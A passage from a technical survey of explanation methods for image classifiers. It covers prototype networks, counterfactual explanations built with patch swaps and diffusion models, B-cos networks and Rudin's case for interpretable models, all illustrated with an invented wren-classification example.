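Schlinge and colleagues traced each similarity back to the pixels with a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, instead of enlarging the grid to draw boxes. The result is a heatmap and needs the same checks as any other.

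### Several prototypes on one part

Two prototypes can also represent the same feature. If both Marsh Wren prototypes represented the eyebrow, the explanation would list one piece of evidence twice, with a score of 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22, and the back would add nothing to the score. The cluster loss does little to prevent this, because it is low as long as one prototype of the right class is close to one patch.

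In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the fault to neural collapse, a pattern observed late in the training of ordinary classifiers. To separate the classes as widely as possible, training pulls each class's feature vectors towards their average. If all the Marsh Wren patches end up near one point, every Marsh Wren prototype must be there too. Earlier networks added penalties for prototypes that were too similar, but the classification error can outweigh these penalties.

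Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes, is a strict rule in place of a penalty. The prototypes of a class must all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, so two of them can never coincide. The score of a class at a patch with features f is

E = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · f)²

where u_k is a prototype and σ_k is a learned weight. Training can reduce σ_k to exactly zero, which removes prototypes that a simple class doesn't need.

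Prototypes at right angles to each other don't necessarily mean different things. Take a patch with the features (1, 2) and weights of 1. The prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute 1 and 4 to the class score, for a total of 5. The prototypes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), also at right angles, contribute 4.84 and 0.16, for the same total. Minimizing the classification error therefore doesn't favor a pair that separates the eyebrow from the back. To address this, Jia and colleagues add one penalty for prototypes whose matches spread across the photo and another for prototypes that match in the same places. They report better accuracy and more faithful explanations than earlier prototype networks on collections of closely related classes. However, the right-angle rule applies only to the prototypes. If the patches of a class still shrank to one point, several prototypes could respond to the same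 patch, and only the penalties would discourage it.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and doesn't learn the prototypes at all. It gives each class five channels of its own, so 200 bird species need 1,000. A softmax across all the channels at each position prevents one patch from strongly supporting several of them. The network takes the highest value in each channel, scales the resulting vector to length 1 and compares it with a fixed target for each class, in which that class's five channels have equal values and the rest are zero. A photo that activates all five equally, and nothing else, has a similarity of 1 to the target, while a photo that activates only one of them has a similarity of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Training therefore favours spreading the evidence over all five.

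To measure collapse, Carretero and colleagues count the different grid positions at which a class's prototypes have their best matches:

collapse = 1 − (number of different positions − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

If five prototypes peak at three positions, the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. On five collections of photos, OPAL's average scores ranged from 0.1% to 4.9%, compared with 72.1% to 93.6% without the competition between channels. The competition keeps the matches apart, but matches at different positions can still fall on the same part, since two neighbouring cells of a coarse grid could both lie on the wren's head.

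### Keeping to the same part

A birdwatcher would also want a prototype that matched the eyebrow in one photo to match the eyebrow in the next. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part across test photos of its class, using parts that people have marked. Stability measures whether it still matches that part after someone adds random noise to the photo. Carretero and colleagues put together results for seven networks on the CUB bird photos:

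| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

The newer networks improve considerably on ProtoPNet, but none leads on both measures. LucidPPN's high consistency may come from a separate model that outlines the bird's parts during training. OPAL does not use such a model and ranks second on both measures, but its consistency is only 50.5 out of 100, so a prototype may still match different parts in different images.

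Accuracy is a poor guide to the consistency and stability of prototypes. When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between OPAL's channels and used an average instead of the highest value in each channel, accuracy on the birds fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

Purity, a related measure, also depends on parts that people have marked. Janusz and colleagues report a purity of 0.47 out of 1 for ProtoQuant, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46. ProtoQuant's matches are far steadier than ProtoPNet's, so prototypes can become more stable without becoming much easier to identify with a part. PIP-Net originally scored 0.93 with a 28 × 28 grid, but a modified version scored only 0.34 with the usual 7 × 7 grid. The fineness of the grid may therefore affect purity as much as the way a network learns its prototypes.

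Some prototypes show background rather than the object. Chen and colleagues noticed this in ProtoPNet and proposed deleting such prototypes after training. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on bird images, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which suggests that the deleted prototypes had contributed to predictions. The remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before. ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped it most, and the researchers point out that classes can easily share backgrounds, as several marsh birds might share reeds.

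### Accuracy against the ordinary network

Prototype networks used to do badly on large collections such as ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. They now come close to the ordinary networks on which researchers build them:

| Backbone | Ordinary network | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% (ProtoQuant) |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.9% (ProtoQuant) |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 80.1% (ProtoQuant) |
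| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.7% | 76.1% (OPAL) |

The ordinary ViT-B/16 in the table averages its patch vectors, as ProtoQuant's version does. The ordinary model reaches 81.1% with the usual classification token, and compared with that, ProtoQuant loses closer to one percentage point of accuracy.

Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL is more accurate than the ordinary network on smaller collections. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, it identified 85.6% of the birds, against 84.2% without prototypes. But Janusz and colleagues got 88.4% from an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny on the same collection. The two teams trained the network differently, so OPAL's advantage may be due as much to training settings as to prototypes.

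High accuracy can also depend on explanations too long to read. On the birds, ProtoQuant reached 87.8% when each species could use the whole codebook. When the researchers limited each species to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes, accuracy dropped to 67.2%. Further training raised the shortened version to 86.1%, only 1.7 points below the original, with a list short enough for a person to look through. The researchers did not report the same experiment for ImageNet.

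### How many matches settle the label

ProtoPNet explains its prediction for a photo by showing a fixed number of top matches, often ten. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked whether those matches guarantee the prediction. They call an explanation abductive if every image that fits it must get the same label.

Their example is a classifier for two species of penguin with five prototypes. One photo's similarities to the prototypes are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, and the classifier labels it a royal penguin, with a score of 115 against 47 for emperor penguin. The best match, at 8, is with a royal penguin's beak, so an explanation limited to one match would show the beak. A second photo has the similarities 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, so its explanation would also show the beak, but the classifier labels it an emperor penguin, with a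 score of 137 against 115 for royal penguin.

The same test applies to the wren. Someone who sees only the eyebrow match of 1.61 knows that no other similarity is higher. This doesn't guarantee the label, because the streaked back could score 0 and both House Wren prototypes 1.61, in which case House Wren would win by 3.22 to 1.61. If the explanation also shows the back match of 0.69, Marsh Wren has 2.30 and the House Wren prototypes can score at most 0.69 each, or 1.38 together, so the two matches guarantee the label.

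Real networks need far more matches. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with ten prototypes per class and added matches in order of strength until the label was certain. On average, this took 239 matches for bird species, 78 for cat and dog breeds, and 25 for car models. The average was below ten only for handwritten digits, at 8.8.

They conclude that nearly all of the usual ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, but the averages don't quite establish that. The average for correctly labelled cars was 12.3, so many of those explanations could have needed ten matches or fewer. The test is also strict, because it allows the hidden similarities to take any values up to the limit, including combinations that no photo could produce. For birds, though, neither point is enough to explain the gap between 10 and 239.

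Some impossible combinations are easy to rule out with geometry. If a patch is close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from another, the patch can't be close to both. For a patch z and prototypes p and q, the triangle inequality gives

d(z, q) ≥ |d(z, p) − d(p, q)|

The squared distance between the wren's eyebrow patch and its prototype is 0.25, so the distance is 0.5. If that prototype is 2 away from the "plain face" prototype, the patch must be at least 1.5 away from "plain face", so their similarity is at most log(3.25 / 2.25) ≈ 0.37. This kind of explanation lists pairs of one patch and one prototype, and Soria and colleagues remove pairs until every remaining pair is necessary.

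The lists are still long. Correctly labelled birds needed 671 pairs on average, while incorrectly labelled ones needed all 98,000 possible pairs of the 2,000 prototypes and 49 positions. Wrong predictions also needed more matches under the simpler method, averaging 352 against 217 for correct ones. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of the explanation as a sign of uncertainty. Length would need to improve on the classifier's own margin, which takes much less computation and probably explains part of the difference, because a prediction with a narrow margin takes more matches to secure.

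## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different prediction. It shows directly what difference would change the prediction, whereas a prototype leaves the viewer to guess which similarity counted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. She can act on this without knowing how the model works.

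### Nearest by which distance

To find the counterfactual x′, Wachter and colleagues solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term penalises the difference between f(x′) and y′, and the second penalises the distance between x and x′. The search can use the same optimisation software as training, but it adjusts the image while keeping the network's weights fixed.

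The invented bottleneck classifier from earlier has a margin of 2a + b − 1.6. The photo among the reeds has an eyebrow value, a, of 0.9 and a back value, b, of 0.8, so its margin is 1.0. The search is for the smallest edit to these values that brings the margin to zero, the boundary between the two species. With the squared Euclidean distance and λ = 1, it stops short of the boundary, at a margin of 0.17, because a larger edit would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the prediction term. With λ = 10, the margin falls to 0.02. Wachter and colleagues therefore keep raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

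The choice of distance decides what the explanation says:

| Distance | Nearest point on the boundary (a, b) | What would have to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.5, 0.6) | A fainter eyebrow and a slightly plainer back |
| Sum of absolute changes | (0.4, 0.8) | A fainter eyebrow |
| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by the feature's usual spread | (0.8, 0.0) | No stripes on the back and a very slightly fainter eyebrow |

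Minimizing the Euclidean distance spreads the change over both values, because two small changes give a smaller distance than one large one. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes alters only the eyebrow value, which moves the margin twice as far per unit. The last row is based on the assumption that values for the back usually vary by 0.3 and values for the eyebrow by only 0.1, so a change to the back adds less to the distance than an equal change to the eyebrow. All three answers are correct for this classifier, but a birdwatcher would learn something different from each.

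Wachter and colleagues recommend the last kind of distance, with the median absolute deviation as the measure of spread. It tends to change few features and allows for features that naturally vary a lot. To show what can go wrong with other distances, they used a small network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would raise the prediction to the average for a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0. With the plain squared Euclidean distance, the answer was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, far outside the normal range, and an exam score of 28.9. Scaling each feature by its spread instead gave a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

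### When the nearest image shows nothing

A photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values instead of two concepts, and a tiny change to each of them can add up to a large change in the margin. The fast gradient sign method, a standard way to attack classifiers, exploits this by moving every value a small step η in whichever direction hurts:

x_adv = x − η · sign(∇ margin)

Suppose each colour value runs from 0 to 1 and the margin's slope with respect to each is 0.001 in size. If the margin is roughly linear near the photo, moving all 150,528 values by two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale can lower the margin by about 150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18. The wren's margin drops from 1.0 to −0.18 and the label becomes House Wren, but the photo looks the same.

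An image like this is an adversarial example. It meets the definition of a counterfactual, since the label has changed and the distance is tiny. Wachter and colleagues noticed that one well-known attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They warned that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations of image classifiers until researchers could better describe what makes an image realistic. An adversarial example is faithful to the model, because the classifier does respond to that pattern, but a birdwatcher can learn from it only that the classifier is fragile.

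Besides meeting the conditions on label and distance, x′ must therefore look like a real photo. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) gives two ways to impose this third condition.

One way to get counterfactuals with changes that people can see is to explain a robust classifier, which is trained to resist adversarial attacks and whose gradients point towards such changes. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, object that robust classifiers are often much less accurate. Swapping one in also means explaining a different model from the one in use. Most recent work instead builds the altered photo from real image parts or with an image generator.

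### Swapping patches

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoided unrealistic pixels by borrowing from a real photo of the other class. For the wren, their method would work like this:

1. Choose a photo that the classifier labels House Wren, and run both photos through the network as far as the last convolutional layer. In the VGG-16 network that they used for birds, this gives each photo a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors.
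2. Replace one cell of the Marsh Wren grid with one cell of the House Wren grid, and compute the new probability of House Wren.
3. Try all 49 × 49 = 2,401 such swaps and keep the one that raises this probability most.
4. Repeat with the remaining cells until the label changes.

On photos of 200 bird species, changing the network's label to a randomly chosen species took an average of 7.4 swaps, and changing it to a similar species took 5.3. The swapped cells lay on the bird 97% of the time. However, most of the pictures that Goyal and colleagues published show only the first swap, which would seldom be enough to change the label. The composite photos also only illustrate the swap, which is made between feature vectors. A feature vector can carry information from outside its own cell, so the change that the network received may differ from the one in the picture.

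Some swaps make little sense to a person. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Overall, the two swapped cells showed the same body part only 20% of the time. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (*Making Heads or Tails*, 2022) required both regions to show the same part and searched several photos of the other class at once. They report explanations that are 27% more semantically consistent than a competing method's, and a search about ten times as fast.

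Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the swaps could teach people to tell birds apart. Machine-learning students who saw the swaps after each mistake later identified 78.8% of test birds, compared with 74.3% for students who saw Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% for students who were told only that they were wrong. With 26 participants, the advantage over Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance.

### Guided diffusion

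Most newer methods use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. In training, software mixes a photo x_0 with random noise ε,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

and the network learns to estimate the noise from the mixture. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. To turn the Marsh Wren into a House Wren, a typical method takes these steps:

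1. Add noise to the photo up to a chosen level. This blurs out details such as the eyebrow but keeps the bird's pose and the general layout.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise, ε̂, and compute a rough clean image, x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.
3. Run the classifier on the rough image and compute the gradient that would make House Wren more likely.
4. Compute a second gradient that would bring the image closer to the original photo.
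5. Remove a little of the noise and nudge the image along both gradients.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left, then check the label.

For example, if ᾱ_t is 0.64, a pixel of 0.5 with noise of 1.0 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the model estimates the noise correctly, step 2 recovers (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. This step is needed because an ordinary classifier isn't trained on noisy photos and gives poor gradients on them.

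DiME, an early method from 2022, computed the clean image by running the generator again at every step. Oueslati and colleagues estimated that this took around 1,800 steps per counterfactual. Its successor, FastDiME, used a quicker estimate like the one in step 2. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduced DVCE, which started from a partly noised photo and added a distance penalty. DVCE could explain any ImageNet classifier, but it relied on a second, robust classifier to keep the search away from invisible changes.

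These methods usually need a generator trained on the same kind of photo. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, instead use generators that already exist, such as Stable Diffusion 3, without further training. They search among the generator's compressed codes for images, z, by minimising

L = β · ℓ(f̂(D(ẑ_t)), y′) + λ₁‖z_t − z_0‖₁ + λ₂‖z_t − z_0‖₂

where D turns a code back into an image, ẑ_t is the rough clean code, ℓ is the classification error for the target class y′ and z_0 is the code of the original. Regions that have barely changed go back to their original state at each step, which keeps the edit small. The method produces images of up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, where fine details are visible.

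In the formula, f̂ is a smoother copy of the classifier that Zeid and Bender want to explain. The copy is trained to imitate the original and to resist attacks, because the original's gradients tend to lead to adversarial examples. The search therefore finds changes that affect the copy's output, so each result has to be checked on the original.

### Confining the edit to a region

A realistic counterfactual can still be hard to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photo of a jay that an earlier method had turned into a bulbul. The method had altered the bird's head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell from the result which of these changes had changed the label.

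Sobieski and colleagues fix a region in advance and leave every pixel outside it unchanged. A model related to diffusion models then fills in the region, guided by the classifier. It starts from a photo with noise only inside the region, so the classifier always receives the rest of the photo without noise. A user can draw the region by hand. Otherwise, software computes an integrated-gradients map, adds up its values in squares of 16 × 16 pixels and keeps the squares with the highest totals, up to about 5% of the photo. On ImageNet, Sobieski and colleagues report realism scores up to four times better than those of earlier methods and up to twice the sparsity.

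If an edit to the bird's head alone turns a jay into a bulbul, the change of label must come from the head, which makes the edit more informative than the scattered ones. But the head may not have been the reason for the original label, because a generator can add new evidence as well as remove old. For example, a generator restricted to the reeds behind the wren might paint a House Wren into them. The automatic regions also inherit the heatmap's faults, so they would never include reeds that the map had wrongly left dark.

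### Editing objects and concepts

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) measures distance in objects rather than pixels. Given a photo that a classifier labels "Stop" from a driver's point of view, the software finds the photo labelled "Move" whose list of objects is most similar. It then finds the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other with the smallest total change. The size of a substitution is the number of links between the two words in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Stable Diffusion makes the edits one at a time until the label changes.

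In a survey, 31 people marked the step in these sequences at which they thought the label should change. They also judged whether the images had obvious faults. The last three rows cover Anthropic's vision-language models from 2024 and early 2025, which received the photos with written instructions.

| Classifier | Edits until its label changed | Edits until people would change it | Images without obvious faults |
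|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.2 | 2.2 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.4 | 2.3 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30% |
| Swin | 6.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.5 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 4.3 | 2.7 | 70% |

In one photo, a car blocks the road. After the software removed the car, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both switched to "Move". DenseNet switched only after six edits, which also removed a building and part of the pavement. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the ordinary classifiers do not use the same concepts as people.

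The survey supports this only weakly. Each sequence ended when the classifier's label changed, so people could not choose a later step than the classifier's. Longer sequences also allowed a larger gap between the two. The Claude models had instructions to pay attention to the semantics of each class, a hint that the other classifiers could not receive. DenseNet may also have reacted to the smudge an edit left behind, rather than failing to detect that the car was gone. Spanos and colleagues describe the survey as an early insight from a small group.

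C-VCE, a method by Oueslati and colleagues, builds concepts into the image generator by adding a concept bottleneck to a diffusion model. A user switches a concept such as "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the generator redraws the face to match. A gradient-based mask limits where the image can change, and the method pulls the rest of the photo back towards the original.

On a collection of celebrity faces, C-VCE made smaller changes than L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. The average pixel difference was 0.0156 for C-VCE and 0.0227 for L-DVCE. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's. C-VCE changed the label slightly less often, in 97.9% of cases compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE.

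What the generator has learned about smiles shapes these edits, and the gradient mask only helps determine where they go. C-VCE is therefore closer to an attribute editor than to a search for changes that would alter a given classifier's label. In a test of adding beards to women, a rare combination in the dataset, C-VCE changed the label in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for L-DVCE. Oueslati and colleagues consider this faithful to the data. This result also suggests a limitation for checking classifiers, because the method can reveal little about how a classifier treats unusual people.

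### Measures and how they conflict

No single number captures whether a counterfactual is good. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, designed their method, SCE, around several requirements at once, and Zeid and Bender build on it. The usual measures are easy to satisfy one at a time:

| Measure | How researchers compute it | What can score well without explaining anything |
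|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of altered photos that get the target label | An adversarial example |
| Closeness | Average difference between the pixels of the two photos | The original photo, unaltered |
| Realism | Similarity between the network features of altered and real photos, often as the Fréchet inception distance (FID) | The original photo, unaltered |
| Sparsity | 1 − (average change / largest change) | One isolated change, relevant or not |
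| Diversity | 1 − cosine similarity between the changes in two counterfactuals for one photo | Two unrelated patterns of noise |

If four features change by 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, sparsity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If all four change by 0.2, sparsity is zero. Changing a single feature by 0.01 would also give 0.75, so sparsity does not measure the size of an edit.

Improving one measure often worsens another. When Oueslati and colleagues pushed L-DVCE towards a flip rate of 100%, its realism score worsened from 11.65 to over 24 (lower is better), and teeth in the edited images began to glow. On the driving photos, an earlier method called ACE changed the label 99.9% of the time with an FID of about 1, while V-CECE's FID was never below 42. But ACE's edits can be so slight that a viewer can't see why the label changed, while V-CECE's edits, such as removing a car, are easy to see.

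Zeid and Bender found a similar conflict when they changed the source of the gradients. They counted a label change as non-adversarial if a smoothed copy of the classifier changed its label too. For blond hair, gradients from the original classifier gave a non-adversarial rate of 44.4% and a diversity of 75.5. Gradients from the smoothed copy raised the rate to 86.7% but lowered diversity to 62.4. Part of the higher diversity score was probably due to noise. SCE, with a generator trained on faces, reached a rate of 100% and a diversity of 74.6 on the same task, so the conflict is not inevitable.

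The non-adversarial rate also favours the researchers' own method, because the classifier that judges the counterfactuals was trained in much the same way as the one that guided the search. A more independent test is to retrain the original classifier using the counterfactuals and see whether it improves. The researchers did this with tissue images in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis. SCE-LITE-HQ removed 47.9% of the classifier's errors, and the next-best method, SCE, removed 22.2%. A high non-adversarial rate evidently doesn't guarantee more useful counterfactuals, since on faces in which hair colour was correlated with gender, DiME removed 21.7% of the errors and SCE-LITE-HQ removed 21.6%, although their non-adversarial rates were 19.5% and 100%.

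### Changes that the classifier did not need

A generator may change more of an image than is needed to change the classifier's label. Spanos and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion adding a blob that resembles a bus. A viewer would conclude that the bus changed the label, when the classifier may only have reacted to a shift in the pixels. The same mistake is possible with the wren photo. A generator trained on wren photos has had few examples of House Wrens among reeds, so when it removes the eyebrow it may also replace the reeds with a fence, even if the classifier ignores backgrounds.

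At high resolution, Zeid and Bender's method turned eyes blue when it turned hair blond, and they conclude that it had identified eye colour as a confounding attribute. But Stable Diffusion has presumably also learned that blond hair and blue eyes go together, so the blue eyes could come from either Stable Diffusion or the classifier.

Anyone can check which changes mattered, because the counterfactual is an ordinary image whose parts can be restored one at a time. Suppose the altered wren photo has a brown eyebrow and a fence in place of the reeds, and its margin is −0.5 (the numbers here are invented). Restoring only the reeds raises the margin to −0.2, but the label is still House Wren, so the fence wasn't needed to change the label. Restoring only the eyebrow raises the margin to 0.7, and the label returns to Marsh Wren. The fence lowered the margin by 0.3, so this classifier uses the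 reeds a little. If restoring the reeds had left the margin at −0.5, the fence would have been purely the generator's contribution.

This check answers the objection for changes that a generator makes, but not for changes that it fails to make. C-VCE's missing beards are an example, since there is no altered image to examine. Spanos and colleagues deliberately used a generator that was not trained on the driving photos, so that it would not reproduce their biases. Such a generator has its own biases, but they are less likely to match the classifier's.

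### Many answers at the same distance

Even a perfect search can have more than one nearest counterfactual. In the bottleneck example, suppose that a change to the eyebrow counts as twice the distance of an equal change to the back. It also moves the margin twice as far, so all points on the boundary from (0.4, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.0) are equally near. The difference is explained by the eyebrow at one end of that line and mostly by the back at the other. If software returns only one counterfactual, the choice is arbitrary and may depend on where the search began.

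Wachter and colleagues accept this and recommend showing several counterfactuals, which they find by starting the search from different random points and keeping the different solutions. Zeid and Bender make the second counterfactual differ from the first by blocking the regions that the first one changed. Some methods are also more consistent than one would expect from the objection. When Goyal and colleagues replaced the photo of the other species with a different photo of the same species, the best swap fell on the same cell of the original 78% of the time. When they changed the species, agreement dropped to 42%, as it should, because the explanation now had to distinguish a different pair of species.

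Even several counterfactuals can't show that a feature is irrelevant. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race and those for white students did not, although the same network scored them all. A white student who saw only his own would have no reason to suspect that race mattered. A birdwatcher who sees three counterfactuals that all change the eyebrow doesn't learn whether the classifier also uses the reeds. To test that, she would have to ask for a counterfactual that changes only the reeds. If the search found none, either the classifier doesn't use the reeds or the generator never tried the right replacement.

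## Explaining a finished model versus building an interpretable one

Most heatmap and counterfactual methods explain a classifier that someone has already trained, while bottleneck and prototype models supply their own explanations. This could suggest that the form of an explanation settles its origin, but every form can be either post-hoc or by design:

| Form | Added to a finished model | Built into the model |
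|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Grad-CAM | B-cos network |
| Concepts | TCAV | Concept bottleneck model |
| Prototypes | Nearest training photo | ProtoPNet |
| Counterfactual | DVCE | C-VCE |

The last cell is the weakest because C-VCE's bottleneck is in the image generator, not the classifier. Intervening on a bottleneck classifier changes a list of concepts, not the photo, so it can't replace C-VCE here.

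### Heatmaps that add up to the score

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic unit of the network so that its calculations would produce a readable heatmap. An ordinary unit's weighted sum of its inputs, x, with weights w, equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), where the cosine is 1 if x and w point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B, usually 2:

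B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

Suppose the inputs are (3, 4), which have length 5. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the output is 5. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the inputs, so an ordinary unit would output 5 × 0.6 = 3, but the B-cos unit outputs only 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. A unit can reach its maximum only if its weights resemble its inputs, so training for high scores pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in photos of the class.

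The B-cos unit still computes a weighted sum, but its weights depend on the input. In the example, (1, 0) shrinks to (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so for any one photo the whole network reduces to

s = W(x) x

where W(x) holds one weight per class for every input value. Software can draw a class's weights as a colour picture, which tends to look like the object. It can also multiply each weight by its input value to get a heatmap whose values add up to the class score.

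A black pixel normally has the value zero, so it cannot contribute to such a sum. Böhle and his colleagues therefore give each pixel six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. The black streaks on a Marsh Wren's back can then get credit, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline would give them none.

Like B-cos networks, many ordinary networks have an exact linear summary for each photo, W(x) x + b(x), where W(x) is the gradient and b(x) collects the effects of the constants inside the network. But the gradient is usually hard to read, and the constants can account for most of the gap between the top two classes without appearing on the map. B-cos networks remove the constants and train the weights to align with the input. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, also notes that ordinary networks allow a similar rewriting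 but that their weights generally lack this alignment.

A heatmap can be exact for one photo and still mislead someone who wants to edit that photo. With inputs of (3, 4) and weights of (1, 0), the heatmap gives the second input no credit. But lowering that input from 4 to 0 would raise the output from 1.8 to 3.0, because the inputs would then point in the same direction as the weights.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, found that in some networks every class received large positive contributions from the edges of the photo, and the network then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The heatmaps correctly showed bright edges, but they were hard to interpret until the researchers subtracted the average map over all classes. Changing the training targets prevented the problem. In their vision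 transformers, the map leaves out the numbers that encode each patch's position, so its values don't quite add up to the score.

The cost in accuracy on ImageNet varies a great deal:

| Backbone | Ordinary network | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% |
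| Large vision transformer | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| Large vision transformer with four convolutional layers in front | 77.9% | 77.8% |

The researchers point out that other teams had carefully tuned the longer training procedure for ConvNeXt, so some of that five-point loss may be avoidable.

To test the maps, they arranged nine photos of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right photo. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%, compared with 26.9% for integrated gradients on the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 11% for chance. The test only measures whether the evidence falls on the right photo, so a map that marked the reeds would score as well as one that marked the eyebrow.

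BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, produce an exact heatmap by scoring each small patch of a photo without using the rest, then averaging the patch scores for each class. Suppose a wren photo has four patches. The eyebrow patch scores Marsh Wren above House Wren by 2.8, the reeds patch does so by 1.2, and the other two score them equally. The average margin is 1.0, and the grid of patch margins is the heatmap.

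Class activation mapping uses the same arithmetic, but in a ResNet the feature vector at the eyebrow may carry information about the reeds, whereas in a BagNet it can do so only if both fall in the same patch. A BagNet therefore can't use the arrangement of distant parts. A pale stripe adds as much to a class's score above the eye as on the tail, provided the patch around it looks the same. Even so, with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, Brendel and Bethge's network had the right class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photos, a more lenient measure than the one in the table. Böhle and colleagues note that a BagNet also reduces to one linear map per photo, but they designed B-cos units to fit into existing architectures.

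### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that post-hoc explanations are the wrong remedy when a decision can seriously harm someone. By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation that is not the model itself must be wrong somewhere.
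2. High-stakes decisions need explanations that are not wrong.
3. Interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes.
4. People should therefore build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model on every input would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

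An explanation could predict every output of a model and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced similar scores without using race directly.

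This reasoning works against explanations that imitate a model across all inputs, but many explanations are much narrower. For example, "With a brown eyebrow, the label would be House Wren" describes the classifier's output on one edited photo. Anyone can check it by running the classifier on that photo, and it can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

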